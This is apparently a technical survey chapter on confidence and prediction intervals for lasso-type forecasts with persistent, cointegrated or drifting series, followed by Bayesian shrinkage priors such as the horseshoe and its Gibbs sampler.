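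Gao and colleagues use monthly US data to test whether unemployment predicts the next month's inflation, with about 110 other series as controls. When the controls are transformed to make them stationary, the ordinary de-biased lasso gives a coefficient of 0.018 (standard error 0.006). When most controls are left untransformed and other labour-market series are excluded, it gives −0.050 (standard error 0.015). Both estimates are significant at the 1% level, but they have opposite signs. The instrument-based estimates for the same two sets of controls are −0.024 (standard error 0.077) and 0.033 (standard error 0.032), and neither is significant. The first interval includes both ordinary estimates, and the second includes only the positive one. These intervals are too wide to establish that unemployment has no predictive value.

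### Intervals from the adaptive lasso

When predictors are persistent but few, *Beyond the Oracle Property* offers an interval that needs no estimate of persistence or of the long-run variance. The adaptive lasso minimises

||y − Xβ||² + ψ Σ_j |β_j|/|β̂_j^OLS|,

where β̂^OLS is the least-squares estimate and ψ sets the overall penalty. With one predictor, the estimate is zero if |β̂^OLS| is at most

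d = √(ψ / (2Σx_t²)),

and otherwise it is β̂^OLS − d²/β̂^OLS. The interval is the adaptive lasso estimate ± d.

This interval always contains the least-squares estimate. If the adaptive lasso returns zero, the least-squares estimate is within d of zero, and otherwise the lasso shrinks the estimate by d²/|β̂^OLS|, which is less than d. As T grows, ψ must grow too, which makes d large compared with the error of least squares. The interval then contains the true coefficient with probability approaching one, uniformly over all values of β. With several predictors, the same idea gives a joint region that the analyst computes numerically.

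The simulations compare this interval with one that assumes the oracle property holds. The oracle-based interval's coverage of small non-zero coefficients is often below 50%, even though it uses the correct distribution, which an analyst with real data could not know. The new interval's coverage is much steadier, especially in large samples or with a large ψ.

The drawback is that the interval has no stated confidence level. Its width depends on ψ, which forecasters usually choose for accuracy. In the paper's application to US unemployment, ψ is chosen by cross-validation from a grid that includes zero. At zero, the formula would give an interval of zero width. The theory rules this out by requiring ψ to grow, but does not specify a value for a particular sample.

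The application uses 13 untransformed predictors and re-estimates the model on a rolling 20-year window. The coefficients on jobless claims and three counts of the unemployed by duration are often small but non-zero, and oracle-based intervals do worst for such coefficients. The adaptive lasso frequently drops the other nine predictors, but the intervals for their coefficients can still be wide, particularly during crises. The paper gives intervals only for coefficients, not for the unemployment forecasts. The theory excludes cointegration among the predictors and keeps their number fixed as T grows.

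### Cointegrated predictors

Cointegration causes a more basic failure, because de-biasing then starts from a lasso estimate that is inconsistent. Chen and colleagues show this with two series. Let x^b be a random walk and x^a = x^b + v, where v is stationary and only v, the gap between the two series, helps to forecast y. If the true effect of v on y is 1, the regression has coefficients of 1 on x^a and −1 on x^b.

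With T = 300 and unit shocks, each series has a standard deviation of about 7, and the scaled penalty penalises each coefficient in proportion to that standard deviation. The gap has a standard deviation of only 1. If λ = 0.07, the lasso shrinks the coefficient of a standardised stationary predictor by 0.07, a little more than one standard error. Ignoring chance correlations, it shrinks each coefficient in the pair by 14 times as much, which removes almost the entire effect. Screening out hundreds of irrelevant predictors would require an even larger λ.

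More data do not help, because the penalty on the true coefficients grows like λ√T, while dropping the pair worsens the fit by only a fixed amount. λ√T must go to infinity for the lasso to handle the other predictors, so the sum of the absolute errors in the lasso's coefficients does not go to zero. The bound on the remainder in the de-biased lasso depends on that sum, so the argument for the correction also fails, and removing the scaling does not solve the problem.

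Folded concave penalties do better because they stop rising once a coefficient is large. The minimax concave penalty (MCP) charges

λ|t| − t²/(2a) for |t| up to aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that,

where t is the coefficient times the predictor's standard deviation and a is a constant, often 3. The smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty (SCAD) has a similar shape. In the example, the lasso charges about 2.0 for the true pair of coefficients, while dropping them raises the average squared error by only 1. An MCP with the same slope at zero charges about 0.06, so keeping the pair is worthwhile.

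A folded penalty makes the fitting criterion non-convex, so it can have many local minima. Chen and colleagues therefore also cap the total penalty. They prove that the best solution under this cap estimates the coefficients consistently, and that its forecast error approaches the unavoidable noise. In simulations with 300 observations and 300 predictors, the lasso's mean squared forecast error was more than 1.7 times that of least squares on the relevant predictors for every λ. The best ratio for SCAD and MCP was close to 1.

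They also forecast euro area unemployment one to three months ahead. SCAD and MCP beat both the lasso and the best of three simple benchmarks in all 18 combinations of horizon, window length and test period, with or without country-level series added to the euro-area predictors. With 37 euro-area predictors besides past unemployment, the lasso kept about two on average, while SCAD and MCP kept about eight.

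These results supply forecasts but no confidence intervals. If every relevant coefficient is large enough, the capped estimate equals least squares on the relevant predictors with probability approaching one. Pötscher and Leeb's objection applies to using least-squares intervals on that basis, since at any sample size some non-zero coefficients are too small to meet the condition. Gao and colleagues also exclude cointegrated predictors from their theory, although their intervals held up in one numerical example with cointegrated controls. They cite Alain Hecq, Luca Margaritella and Stephan Smeekes, who test for Granger causality in large VARs with cointegrated series by selecting control variables instead of de-biasing.

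### Differencing the data first

Forecasters often avoid these problems by replacing each trending series with its change from the previous period. This makes a unit-root series stationary, so the methods of the previous section apply. But it is not always enough. After applying the recommended transformations to their US data, Gao and colleagues still could not reject a unit root in 9% of the control series, both before and after 1994.

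Differencing also discards information about levels. Suppose again that the gap v between two series predicts y. The latest change in the gap explains a share (1 − φ)/2 of the predictable variation, where φ is the gap's autocorrelation. This share is half when φ = 0 but only 5% when φ = 0.9. Adding lagged changes recovers more of the variation but requires estimating more coefficients. An analyst who knows which gap matters, such as the spread between two interest rates, can include it directly and difference everything else, but with hundreds of series the relevant combinations are usually unknown. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that untransformed data can give better forecasts, particularly when the outcome is highly persistent.

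### Coefficients that drift

A series can also be non-stationary because its relationship with other series changes. Bodelet, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026), in *Local Inference for High-dimensional Time Series*, let β vary smoothly with the date and estimate it at a chosen point u, measured as a share of the sample. Their local lasso minimises

(1/(Tw)) Σ_t K((t/T − u)/w)(y_t − x_t'β)² + 2λ(u)||β||₁,

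where K gives most weight to observations near u and none to those more than w/2 away. The correction puts the same weights into the nodewise regression and into the covariances between predictors and residuals. The standard error uses a local estimate of the long-run variance.

The bandwidth w determines how much data the estimate uses. With 600 months and w = 0.2, the estimate uses only 120 months, so even 130 predictors outnumber the observations. However, only predictors that matter near u count towards sparsity, and these may be few.

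De-biasing removes shrinkage but not the error from averaging over dates with different coefficients. Suppose the coefficient on a single standardised predictor rises steadily by 0.05 every five years, the noise has standard deviation 1, and every month in the window has equal weight. With a 60-month window, the nominal 95% interval is ± 0.25 and covers the coefficient at the end of the window about 95% of the time. With 120 months the interval narrows to ± 0.18 and coverage falls to 91%, and with 240 months the interval is ± 0.13 and coverage is 66%.

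For a fixed number of predictors, the most accurate estimate uses a w proportional to T^(−1/3), and its error shrinks at the same rate. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data, compared with four times when the coefficients are constant. A valid interval requires an even smaller w, to make the averaging error negligible relative to the standard error. Bodelet and colleagues add a second condition on w to limit the effect of changes in the predictors' behaviour. Under both conditions, they prove that the corrected coefficient is approximately normal.

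The theory requires the series to be nearly stationary within each window, which excludes unit roots. It also assumes smooth change, so it doesn't allow for abrupt breaks. The theory covers only dates with data on both sides, but a forecaster wants the coefficient at the end of the sample, where the window contains only earlier data. If the coefficient is trending, there are then no errors from later dates to cancel those from earlier ones.

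### Which series have a valid interval

The options for a single coefficient depend on the type of series.

| Series | Interval | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary, constant coefficients | De-biased lasso with long-run variance | Approximate sparsity |
| Unit roots or near-unit roots, many predictors | De-biased lasso with instrument | Unforecastable noise, very few relevant predictors |
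| Unit roots or near-unit roots, few predictors | Adaptive lasso estimate ± d | No stated confidence level |
| Cointegrated, many predictors | None from these methods | SCAD and MCP give point forecasts only |
| Smoothly drifting coefficients, nearly stationary within each window | Local de-biased lasso | Dates away from the ends of the sample |
| Unit roots and drifting coefficients together | None from these methods | Each repair assumes the other problem away |

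## From corrected coefficients to a forecast interval

The intervals so far cover one or a few coefficients at a time. A forecast needs the conditional mean x_{T+1}'β, which combines all N coefficients. Nearly every entry of x_{T+1} is non-zero, because in any month almost every series is above or below its mean. With many predictors, replacing β with the corrected vector b to remove shrinkage makes the forecast much less accurate. From here on, x stands for x_{T+1}.

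### How noise accumulates

Suppose there are 100 observations and 200 uncorrelated, standardised predictors, five of which matter. Each corrected coefficient has a variance of about σ²/T, or 0.01σ². The forecast x'b multiplies each coefficient by an entry of x and adds the results, so its noise variance is about ||x||²σ²/T, where ||x||² is the sum of the squared entries of x. For standardised predictors that sum is about N, which gives

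(N/T)σ² = 2σ².

The squared error of the lasso forecast is of order σ²s log N/T, here about 0.26σ². This figure and the 2σ² are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the constant multiplying the lasso's depends on λ and the coefficients. The remainder in b adds to the 2σ². If the lasso's errors were independent of X, it would add about N/T times the lasso's squared error, or another 0.5σ².

Correlation between the predictors does not change the first figure. With correlated predictors, the noise variance is about σ²x'Σ⁻¹x/T, and x'Σ⁻¹x still averages N when x comes from the same distribution as the sample.

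With σ = 1, these variances imply a 95% prediction interval of ± 2.20 around the lasso forecast and ± 3.39 around x'b, even without the remainder. If the five relevant coefficients are all 0.5, always forecasting the mean gives an interval of ± 2.94, so in this example correcting every coefficient gives a worse forecast than using no predictors.

Setting the small entries of b back to zero, as Zhang and Zhang recommend, removes most of the noise. Zhang and Politis (2020), in *Ridge Regression Revisited*, do this with ridge regression. They correct the estimates for shrinkage, drop those below a threshold and forecast with the rest. Their theory assumes that the coefficients to drop lie clearly below the threshold, that the others lie clearly above it, and that the dropped coefficients add almost nothing to the forecast. Pötscher and Leeb's objection applies here too. The theory also treats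 the predictors as fixed and the noise as independent, so it does not cover regressions on lagged values of y.

### Correcting the forecast directly

A better approach treats x'β as a single unknown number and corrects only that. Cai, Cai and Guo (2019), in *Optimal Statistical Inference for Individualized Treatment Effects in High-dimensional Models*, developed it to predict how a patient will respond to a treatment, with x holding the patient's characteristics. The estimate is

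x'β̂ + m'X'(y − Xβ̂)/T,

where the vector m, the correction direction, depends on x. Subtracting x'β leaves the error

m'X'u/T + (Σ̂m − x)'(β − β̂).

The first term is noise with variance σ²m'Σ̂m/T, and the second is the remainder. If x has a one in position j and zeros elsewhere, the correction is the one for coefficient j alone.

Javanmard and Montanari's rule for choosing m extends to any x. It minimises m'Σ̂m while keeping every entry of Σ̂m − x within μ||x|| of zero, with μ of order √(log N/T). The rule fails when x is dense, meaning most of its entries are non-zero. In the example, √(log N/T) is 0.23 and ||x|| is about 14.1, so the tolerance is about 3.25. The largest of 200 standard normal entries is typically about 2.9 in absolute value, so m = 0 usually satisfies the constraint, and no other choice has a lower variance. The correction and the reported standard error are then both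 zero, and the interval has zero width around the uncorrected lasso forecast.

Cai and colleagues prevent this with one more constraint, which keeps x'Σ̂m within μ||x||² of ||x||². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, m'Σ̂m is then at least

(1 − μ)²||x||⁴ / x'Σ̂x,

so the noise term cannot vanish. They prove that it dominates the remainder for every x, dense or sparse, as long as s is well below √T/log N. The corrected forecast is then approximately normal, and its standard error is σ̂√(m'Σ̂m/T). The proof does not require Σ⁻¹ to be sparse, but it assumes independent observations. In the example, the lower limit on the variance is about 1.2σ², compared with 2σ² for x'b. This saving disappears as T grows, because μ shrinks.

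Cai and colleagues simulated two treatment groups, with 501 coefficients per group, and estimated the difference between the groups' conditional means. The true difference was 1.08 and the noise variance was 1. They multiplied the entries of x for the 490 irrelevant predictors by a scale factor, so a low factor makes x nearly sparse. The error columns show root mean squared errors.

| Scale factor | Observations per group | Coverage, corrected forecast | Width, corrected forecast | Coverage, plug-in b | Error, corrected forecast | Error, plug-in b | Error, lasso |
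|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 97% | 9.33 | 81% | 2.10 | 2.56 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 97% | 3.49 | 85% | 0.83 | 1.49 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 94% | 2.27 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 95% | 0.85 | 88% | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 91% | 1.67 | 80% | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 94% | 0.62 | 84% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Choosing a direction for each x gives far better coverage than plugging in the corrected coefficients. But when x is fully dense and each group has 100 observations, the interval's width is nine times the quantity being estimated. The plain lasso is also more than twice as accurate in this case. Its bias of 0.61 is nearly as large as its standard deviation of 0.66, so the usual interval around it would be invalid even though its point forecast is the best of the three. The corrected forecast beats the lasso at both sample sizes only when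 the scale factor is 0.1.

### Why the variance is so large

Zhu and Bradic (2016), in *Linear Hypothesis Testing in Dense High-Dimensional Linear Models*, rewrite the regression so that x'β becomes the coefficient on a single artificial predictor. They split the predictors of each past period into two uncorrelated parts,

x_t = x z_t + w_t, with z_t = x'Σ⁻¹x_t / x'Σ⁻¹x.

The number z_t measures how far the predictors at date t lay in the direction of the new x. Substituting this into the model gives

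y_t = z_t (x'β) + w_t'β + u_t.

With uncorrelated predictors, z_t has a variance of about 1/N, so its standard deviation in the example is only 0.07. Past periods rarely resemble the new one in all 200 predictors, so the sample has little variation for estimating the slope x'β. If the relevant coefficients are all 0.5 and σ = 1, the other two terms have a combined variance of about 2.25, and the standard error of the slope is about 2.1.

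To test whether x'β equals some value g, Zhu and Bradic average z_t(y_t − z_t g) over the sample and divide by the standard error of that average. The values of g that the test does not reject form a confidence interval. If the analyst knows Σ, the test works even if β is not sparse, because it treats w_t'β as extra noise instead of estimating β. They also extend the test to unknown Σ. The interval's length is of order ||x||/√T, the same as for the corrected forecast.

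### The shortest possible interval

No method can produce a much shorter interval without further information. Cai and Guo (2015), in *Confidence Intervals for High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, derive the shortest expected length for an interval that covers x'β at every β with at most s non-zero coefficients. Their results assume Gaussian predictors, independent observations and non-zero entries of x that are similar in size.

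| Predictor values x | Order of the shortest length | Can the interval adjust to an unknown s? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: at most about s non-zero entries | σ‖x‖(1/√T + s log N/T) | Only if s is at most about √T/log N |
| Dense: far more than s² non-zero entries | σ max\|x_j\| s√(log N/T) | No |

In the example s² is 25, so an x with 200 entries of 1 or −1 counts as dense. The shortest possible interval then has length of order 1.15σ, slightly below the 1.41σ that √(N/T) gives for a corrected forecast. Cai and Guo reach this limit with an interval centred on the lasso forecast itself, because removing the bias would add too much variance.

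That interval is impractical because the forecaster has to know s and compute a difficult quantity. Its leading constant also exceeds 1,000, although a cap that grows with log N limits the width. An interval that is valid for up to s relevant predictors must be this long even when far fewer are relevant, because the lasso's bias cannot be estimated accurately enough from the data to justify a shorter one. Knowing Σ and σ does not remove this problem when x is dense. Cai and colleagues later proved a related result for tests. If the analyst knows only that s is at most some bound of √N or more, no test can reliably detect deviations smaller than order ||x||/√T, the order their corrected forecast achieves.

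These limits protect against the least favourable β for a given x. Suppose the lasso's estimates of the five relevant coefficients are each wrong by 0.23σ, and the entries of x are 1 or −1. If every error has the same sign as the matching entry of x, the errors add up to 1.15σ. If the signs are unrelated, the errors partly cancel and their sum is typically about 0.51σ, the square root of the 0.26σ² above. A forecaster who wants correct coverage on average over many dates can use the smaller figure. For a particular date, the forecaster cannot tell from the data whether the signs match. As in the earlier shrinkage example, they are most likely to match when the predictors imply an unusually high or low outcome.

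### Adding the new noise

A prediction interval also needs the noise variance σ², and the usual estimates come from the lasso's residuals. The simplest is ||y − Xβ̂||²/T. The scaled lasso, which Cai and Guo use, minimises

||y − Xβ||²/(2Tσ) + σ/2 + λ₀||β||₁

over β and σ together. This makes the penalty proportional to the noise level, but at the solution σ̂² is still the average squared residual.

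The lasso makes this average too small by fitting some of the noise and too large by leaving some of the signal unexplained. The net effect depends on λ. The table shows this effect for 100 observations, 90 uncorrelated standardised predictors and σ = 1. Five of the predictors have coefficients so large that the lasso never drops them, and the rest are irrelevant. The last column gives the coverage of the lasso forecast ± 1.96σ̂, averaged over new predictor values.

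| λ | Predictors kept | Average squared residual | Forecast error variance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 32 | 0.59 | 1.23 | 83% |
| 0.15 | 16 | 0.87 | 1.20 | 91% |
| 0.20 | 9 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 93% |
| 0.25 | 6 | 1.24 | 1.36 | 94% |

Residuals are most misleading when λ is small. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by T minus the number of predictors kept, instead of by T, raises coverage in the first row from 83% to 90%. In the last row σ̂² overestimates σ², but this helps the prediction interval, because the signal the lasso missed in the sample will also be missing from its next forecast. In an interval for a coefficient or a conditional mean, the same overestimate only adds width.

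In an extreme case from Cai and colleagues' simulations, many small coefficients declined slowly, with 100 observations per group and a scale factor of 0.2. The interval for the difference in conditional means was 10 wide and covered the true value in essentially every sample, compared with a width of 2.3 when the coefficients declined quickly. Cai and colleagues attribute the excess coverage to an overestimated variance.

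Quantile regression avoids estimating σ² by modelling the ends of the prediction interval directly, such as the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of y given x. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Inference for Individualized Quantile Treatment Effects in High-dimensional Models* (2025) extends the correction for a given x to quantile regression, again for the difference between two treatment groups.

Correcting the centre of a prediction interval usually matters less than estimating its width well. In the example with 200 predictors, new noise makes up 79% of the lasso's forecast error variance. Removing the lasso's own error completely would narrow the interval by 11%, from ± 2.20 to ± 1.96. A correction widens the interval if it leaves an error variance above 0.26σ², and the corrected forecast's variance is at least 1.2σ².

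Errors in β̂ matter more when the target is an average over several future periods, because the noise averages out but these errors may not. If the noise is independent and the predictors keep their current values for twelve periods, the noise variance of the average falls to 0.083σ², while the error from the lasso's coefficient estimates stays at 0.26σ². A nominal 95% interval that allows only for noise would then cover 66% of outcomes.

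### Forecasting several steps ahead

An iterated forecast applies a one-step model repeatedly, using each forecast as the input to the next. This multiplies coefficients together, so their errors compound. Suppose y follows an autoregression with coefficient 0.9 and the lasso shrinks the estimate to 0.8. The one-step forecast's distance from the mean is then 11% too small. At six steps, the forecast uses 0.8⁶ = 0.26 instead of 0.9⁶ = 0.53, so the distance is 51% too small.

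De-biasing the coefficient removes most of this bias but does not give a standard error for the forecast. To a first approximation, an error in the coefficient φ changes φ⁶ by 6φ⁵ times the error, or 3.5 times at φ = 0.9. In a VAR, each step multiplies the current forecast by matrices of coefficients, so noise from every corrected entry accumulates at each step. With more series than observations, noise alone can make a fully corrected matrix explosive, even if the series are unrelated and have no persistence.

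A direct forecast avoids these products by regressing y_t on predictors from h periods earlier, with a separate fit for each horizon. Its errors overlap and are therefore correlated, so the standard error of a coefficient uses the long-run variance. The width of the prediction interval depends on the ordinary variance of the h-step error. Overlap doesn't change this variance but makes it harder to estimate. If each twelve-month error is the sum of twelve independent, equally large monthly shocks, a variance estimate from 240 overlapping errors is only about as precise as one from 30 independent errors. The standard error of σ̂ is then about 13% of σ, compared with 5% for 240 independent errors.

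A forecaster who publishes a whole path also needs to decide whether the intervals should cover each horizon separately or all of them together. If the errors at ten horizons were independent, ten separate 95% intervals would all contain their outcomes about 60% of the time. The Bonferroni correction widens each interval from ± 1.96 to ± 2.81 standard deviations. *Robust bootstrap prediction intervals for univariate and multivariate autoregressive time series models* (2020) uses the same correction to combine intervals for the series of a VAR into one region.

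### Bootstrap prediction intervals

The bootstrap can combine estimation error and new noise without a formula for either. A residual bootstrap for y_{T+h} has five steps:

1. Fit the lasso and subtract the mean from its residuals.
2. Draw T + h residuals at random with replacement, and use the fitted model to build an artificial series from them.
3. Refit the lasso to the first T artificial observations, forecast the artificial value at T + h, and record the forecast error.
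4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times or more.
5. Add the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of these errors to the real forecast.

*LLM-Powered CPI Prediction Inference with Online Text Time Series* (2025) uses a residual bootstrap of this kind to build intervals for consumer price forecasts, and proves that their coverage approaches the nominal level for any fixed horizon. The proof requires the artificial series to be stationary.

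Step 3 records errors rather than forecasts because adding the errors to the real forecast can correct the lasso's bias. In the earlier example with five relevant predictors, all one standard deviation above their means, the lasso forecast is typically too low by 1. If the artificial forecasts use the real x, refitting makes them too low by 0.96, so the correction removes nearly all of the bias. This works only for coefficients that the lasso keeps. If the lasso has set a relevant coefficient to zero, the artificial samples are generated with that coefficient at zero, and the missed signal affects the interval only through the size of the residuals.

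Bootstrap estimates repeat the shrinkage in the original estimates. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) finds that intervals taken directly from them have average coverage well below the nominal level for ridge regression coefficients, and lower still for the lasso.

Even where the residual bootstrap is valid, its coverage is guaranteed only on average over samples. *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees* (2020) shows that for about half of samples, the interval's coverage conditional on the sample is below the nominal level. It offers a modified bootstrap that lets the analyst choose the probability that conditional coverage reaches the nominal level. The theory covers a fixed number of predictors and leaves the high-dimensional case open.

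Karmakar, Chudý and Wu (2020), in *Long-term prediction intervals with many covariates*, use a simpler method to build an interval for the average over the next m periods. They fit a lasso, average every run of m consecutive residuals, and add the quantiles of these averages to the forecast. They prove that the quantiles are consistent even when the noise has heavy tails or long memory and N is much larger than T.

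The method fails when m is large relative to T. Residuals from a model with an intercept sum to zero over the sample, so long averages of them are too small. With independent noise, no predictors and m equal to half the sample, the averages have a standard deviation only 58% as large as that of the actual forecast errors. A nominal 95% interval then covers at most about 74% of outcomes. Karmakar and colleagues therefore add a bootstrap:

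1. Fit the lasso and keep the residuals.
2. Join randomly chosen blocks of consecutive residuals, with random lengths, until the new series has T values. The blocks preserve most of the serial correlation. Repeat this many times.
3. Average the last m values of each new series.
4. Estimate the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of these averages, using a kernel to smooth their distribution.
5. Add both quantiles to the average of the forecasts for horizons 1 to m.

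In simulations by Karmakar and colleagues, this raised coverage where the plain quantiles fell short. They conjecture that the bootstrap step is valid and leave the proof to later work. The procedure never refits the lasso, so it accounts for estimation error only to the extent that it appears in the residuals. It also needs future values of the predictors. In an application to hourly electricity prices over 17 weeks, they replaced future weather with averages from earlier years, which adds an error that in-sample residuals do not contain.

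Using errors from past forecasts avoids some of these problems. In *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025), a benchmark method fits a lasso to 396 days of data and draws errors from its forecasts over the previous 240 days. Each draw is a vector of ten errors, one for each part of the trading period before delivery, so the simulated price paths keep the dependence between these errors. If conditions have not changed since, the errors include the combined effect of new noise, shrinkage and missed signal.

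### Forecasting questions that de-biasing can answer

De-biasing works well when a question involves only a few coefficients. The main case is testing for Granger causality, and *Bootstrap Based Inference for Sparse High-Dimensional Time Series Models* (2018) provides such tests for large groups of VAR coefficients.

*Confidence intervals for parameters in high-dimensional sparse vector autoregression* (2020) compares six methods for individual VAR coefficients over 1,000 replications. It recommends Zhang and Zhang's version of the de-biased lasso in short samples and bootstrapping the de-biased estimate in longer ones, where the bootstrap also has reliable coverage and gives shorter intervals. Javanmard and Montanari's version and bootstrapping a lasso refitted by least squares both sometimes had about 99% coverage at a nominal 95%.

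Comparing two forecasts is another good use of b. Suppose a statistical office revises one series, or a central bank asks how its inflation forecast would change if the interest rate were higher and every other predictor stayed the same. The two vectors of predictors then differ in only one entry, so the change in the forecast depends on only one coefficient. With 100 observations and 200 uncorrelated predictors, b_j estimates the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in predictor j with a standard error of 0.1σ. The standard error for the level of the same forecast, using all of b, is about 1.4σ.

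A forecaster who keeps only statistically significant predictors will discard many that would have improved the forecast slightly. Adding one uncorrelated predictor with coefficient β_j to a least-squares forecast lowers the expected squared error by about β_j² and raises it by about σ²/T, so the predictor helps whenever its true coefficient exceeds one standard error. But a 5% test detects a coefficient of 1.5 standard errors only about a third of the time.

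## How Bayesian models carry selection uncertainty into a forecast

De-biasing starts from one lasso fit and corrects one estimate at a time. A Bayesian model instead produces a joint distribution for all N coefficients, allowing for different sets of relevant predictors, and uses that distribution to compute the forecast.

### The lasso as a posterior mode

Suppose the noise is normal and each coefficient has a Laplace prior, with density (a/2σ) exp(−a|β_j|/σ). For a given σ, minus the log of the posterior density is, up to a constant,

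||y − Xβ||²/(2σ²) + (a/σ)||β||₁.

Multiplying by 2σ²/T gives the lasso criterion with λ = aσ/T. The lasso estimate is therefore the posterior mode, the point where the posterior density is highest, as Tibshirani noted when he introduced the method. In *The Bayesian Lasso*, Park and Casella (2008) compute the rest of the posterior.

The implied prior can be very tight. With T = 100, σ = 1 and λ = 0.2, a is 20, and the prior probability that a coefficient exceeds 0.5 in absolute value is about 1 in 22,000. We should therefore expect strong shrinkage if the true coefficient is 0.5.

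The mode can be exactly zero because the Laplace density has a sharp peak there, which weak evidence does not move. However, both the prior and the posterior give zero probability to any single value, including zero. In the same example, with uncorrelated predictors, a least-squares coefficient of 0.15 gives a lasso estimate of 0, so the lasso drops the predictor. The posterior shows how doubtful that decision is, with a mean of 0.043, a 95% credible interval from −0.06 to 0.18, and a 77% probability that the coefficient is positive.

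Applied work is sometimes unclear about this difference. Taveeapiradeecharoen and Arwatchanakarn (2025), in *Forecasting Thai inflation from univariate Bayesian regression*, write that a Laplace prior shrinks some coefficients exactly to zero. This is true of the posterior mode, but not of the posterior mean or random draws from the posterior.

Park and Casella scale the prior by σ, as above, because otherwise the posterior can have two peaks. In their example with one predictor and ten observations, one peak has a coefficient near the least-squares estimate of 5 and little noise, while the other has a coefficient near zero and much more noise. They also fit the model to data on 442 diabetes patients, using ten predictors. The posterior medians were close to the lasso estimates, but none was exactly zero, and four of the least-squares estimates were outside the corresponding 95% credible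 intervals.

The penalty can also have a prior. In the diabetes data, the penalty's 95% credible interval ran from 0.14 to 0.49, but averaging over this range barely changed the intervals for the coefficients. Hahn and Carvalho (2014), in *Decoupling shrinkage and selection in Bayesian linear models*, cite evidence that averaging over the penalty gives better forecasts than choosing one value by cross-validation.

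### Three priors

Many shrinkage priors have the form β_j ~ N(0, σ²v_j) and differ only in the distribution of v_j, which sets the prior variance of each coefficient.

- **Laplace.** v_j is exponential with mean 2/a². The density of β_j has a finite peak at zero and tails that fall exponentially.
- **Spike-and-slab.** v_j is c² with probability q and 0 otherwise, so the prior is (1 − q)δ₀ + q N(0, σ²c²), where δ₀ puts all its probability on exactly zero. The shape is a spike at zero on top of a wide, low bell curve.
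- **Horseshoe.** v_j = g²ℓ_j², where the global scale g applies to all coefficients and each local scale ℓ_j has the half-Cauchy density 2/(π(1 + ℓ_j²)) for positive ℓ_j. The density of β_j is infinite at zero and has very heavy tails.

Carvalho, Polson and Scott (2010), in *The horseshoe estimator for sparse signals*, proposed the third prior. Its density has no simple formula, but for σ = g = 1 they prove that it lies between

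(K/2) log(1 + 4/β_j²) and K log(1 + 2/β_j²), with K = 1/√(2π³) ≈ 0.127.

*Horseshoe Priors and MDP* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) explains that these bounds imply a density that grows like −log|β_j| near zero and falls only like 1/β_j² far from it.

### How much of a coefficient survives

For uncorrelated, standardised predictors and a known v_j, the posterior mean is (1 − κ_j) times the least-squares coefficient, where

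κ_j = 1/(1 + Tv_j)

is the shrinkage factor. Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, use this factor to compare priors. A κ_j of 1 removes the coefficient and a κ_j of 0 leaves it alone. The spike-and-slab allows only two values, 1 and 1/(1 + Tc²). The horseshoe allows everything in between but favours the two ends, and when Tg² = 1 the density of κ_j is U-shaped, which gave the prior its name.

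Since v_j is unknown, the posterior averages κ_j over the values of v_j that fit the data. The table gives the posterior means and, in brackets, the share of the least-squares coefficient that remains. T is 100 and σ is 1, so the standard error is 0.1. The Laplace prior has a = 20, the spike-and-slab has q = 0.1 and c = 0.5, and the horseshoe has g = 0.01.

| Least-squares coefficient | Laplace | Spike-and-slab | Horseshoe |
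|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.027 (27%) | 0.003 (3%) | 0.007 (7%) |
| 0.3 | 0.121 (40%) | 0.180 (60%) | 0.111 (37%) |
| 0.5 | 0.300 (60%) | 0.481 (96%) | 0.452 (90%) |

The Laplace prior keeps more of the small coefficient, which is probably noise, and less of the large one, which is probably real. It takes about 0.2 off any large coefficient, as the lasso does. Lowering a would reduce this bias but let through more noise. The horseshoe mostly avoids this trade-off, because its bias goes to zero as the coefficient grows.

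Carvalho and colleagues compared the Laplace and horseshoe priors on simulated sparse data, where each observation was a signal plus noise with variance 1. When 5% of the signals were non-zero and had heavy tails, the total squared error was 250 without shrinkage, 171 with the Laplace prior and 32 with the horseshoe. When half the signals were non-zero and had lighter tails, the horseshoe reduced the error only from 251 to 244.

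The spike-and-slab also gives each predictor an inclusion probability, the posterior probability that its coefficient is not zero. For the coefficient of 0.3 in the table, it is 62%. This probability depends heavily on the slab. With c = 5 instead of 0.5, it falls to 17%, although the coefficient is three standard errors from zero. A very wide slab spreads its probability over huge coefficients that the data rule out, so zero becomes the better explanation. Widening the slab therefore favours smaller models, even if the analyst does it to seem neutral.

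When the data contain little information about a coefficient, the horseshoe's heavy tails can let it take extreme values. Piironen and Vehtari's regularised horseshoe replaces v_j with c²v_j/(c² + v_j), which keeps the prior standard deviation from exceeding cσ. Small coefficients still shrink as before.

### One cycle of the Gibbs sampler

The posterior under the horseshoe has no formula, so analysts draw from it by simulation. A Gibbs sampler draws each group of parameters in turn, given the latest values of all the others. The half-Cauchy distributions make some of these draws awkward. Makalic and Schmidt (2015), in *A simple sampler for the horseshoe estimator*, solve this by adding an auxiliary variable for each scale, ν_j for ℓ_j and ξ for g. Every draw then comes from a normal distribution or an inverse gamma distribution IG(shape, scale), the distribution of a number whose reciprocal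 is gamma distributed. With y and the predictors centred at zero, one cycle is:

1. **Coefficients.** Draw β from N(A⁻¹X'y, σ²A⁻¹), where A = X'X + V⁻¹ and V is a diagonal matrix with entries g²ℓ_j².
2. **Local scales.** Draw each ℓ_j² from IG(1, 1/ν_j + β_j²/(2g²σ²)), then ν_j from IG(1, 1 + 1/ℓ_j²).
3. **Global scale.** Draw g² from IG((N + 1)/2, 1/ξ + Σ_j β_j²/(2σ²ℓ_j²)), then ξ from IG(1, 1 + 1/g²).
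4. **Noise variance.** Draw σ² from IG((T + N)/2, ||y − Xβ||²/2 + Σ_j β_j²/(2g²ℓ_j²)).

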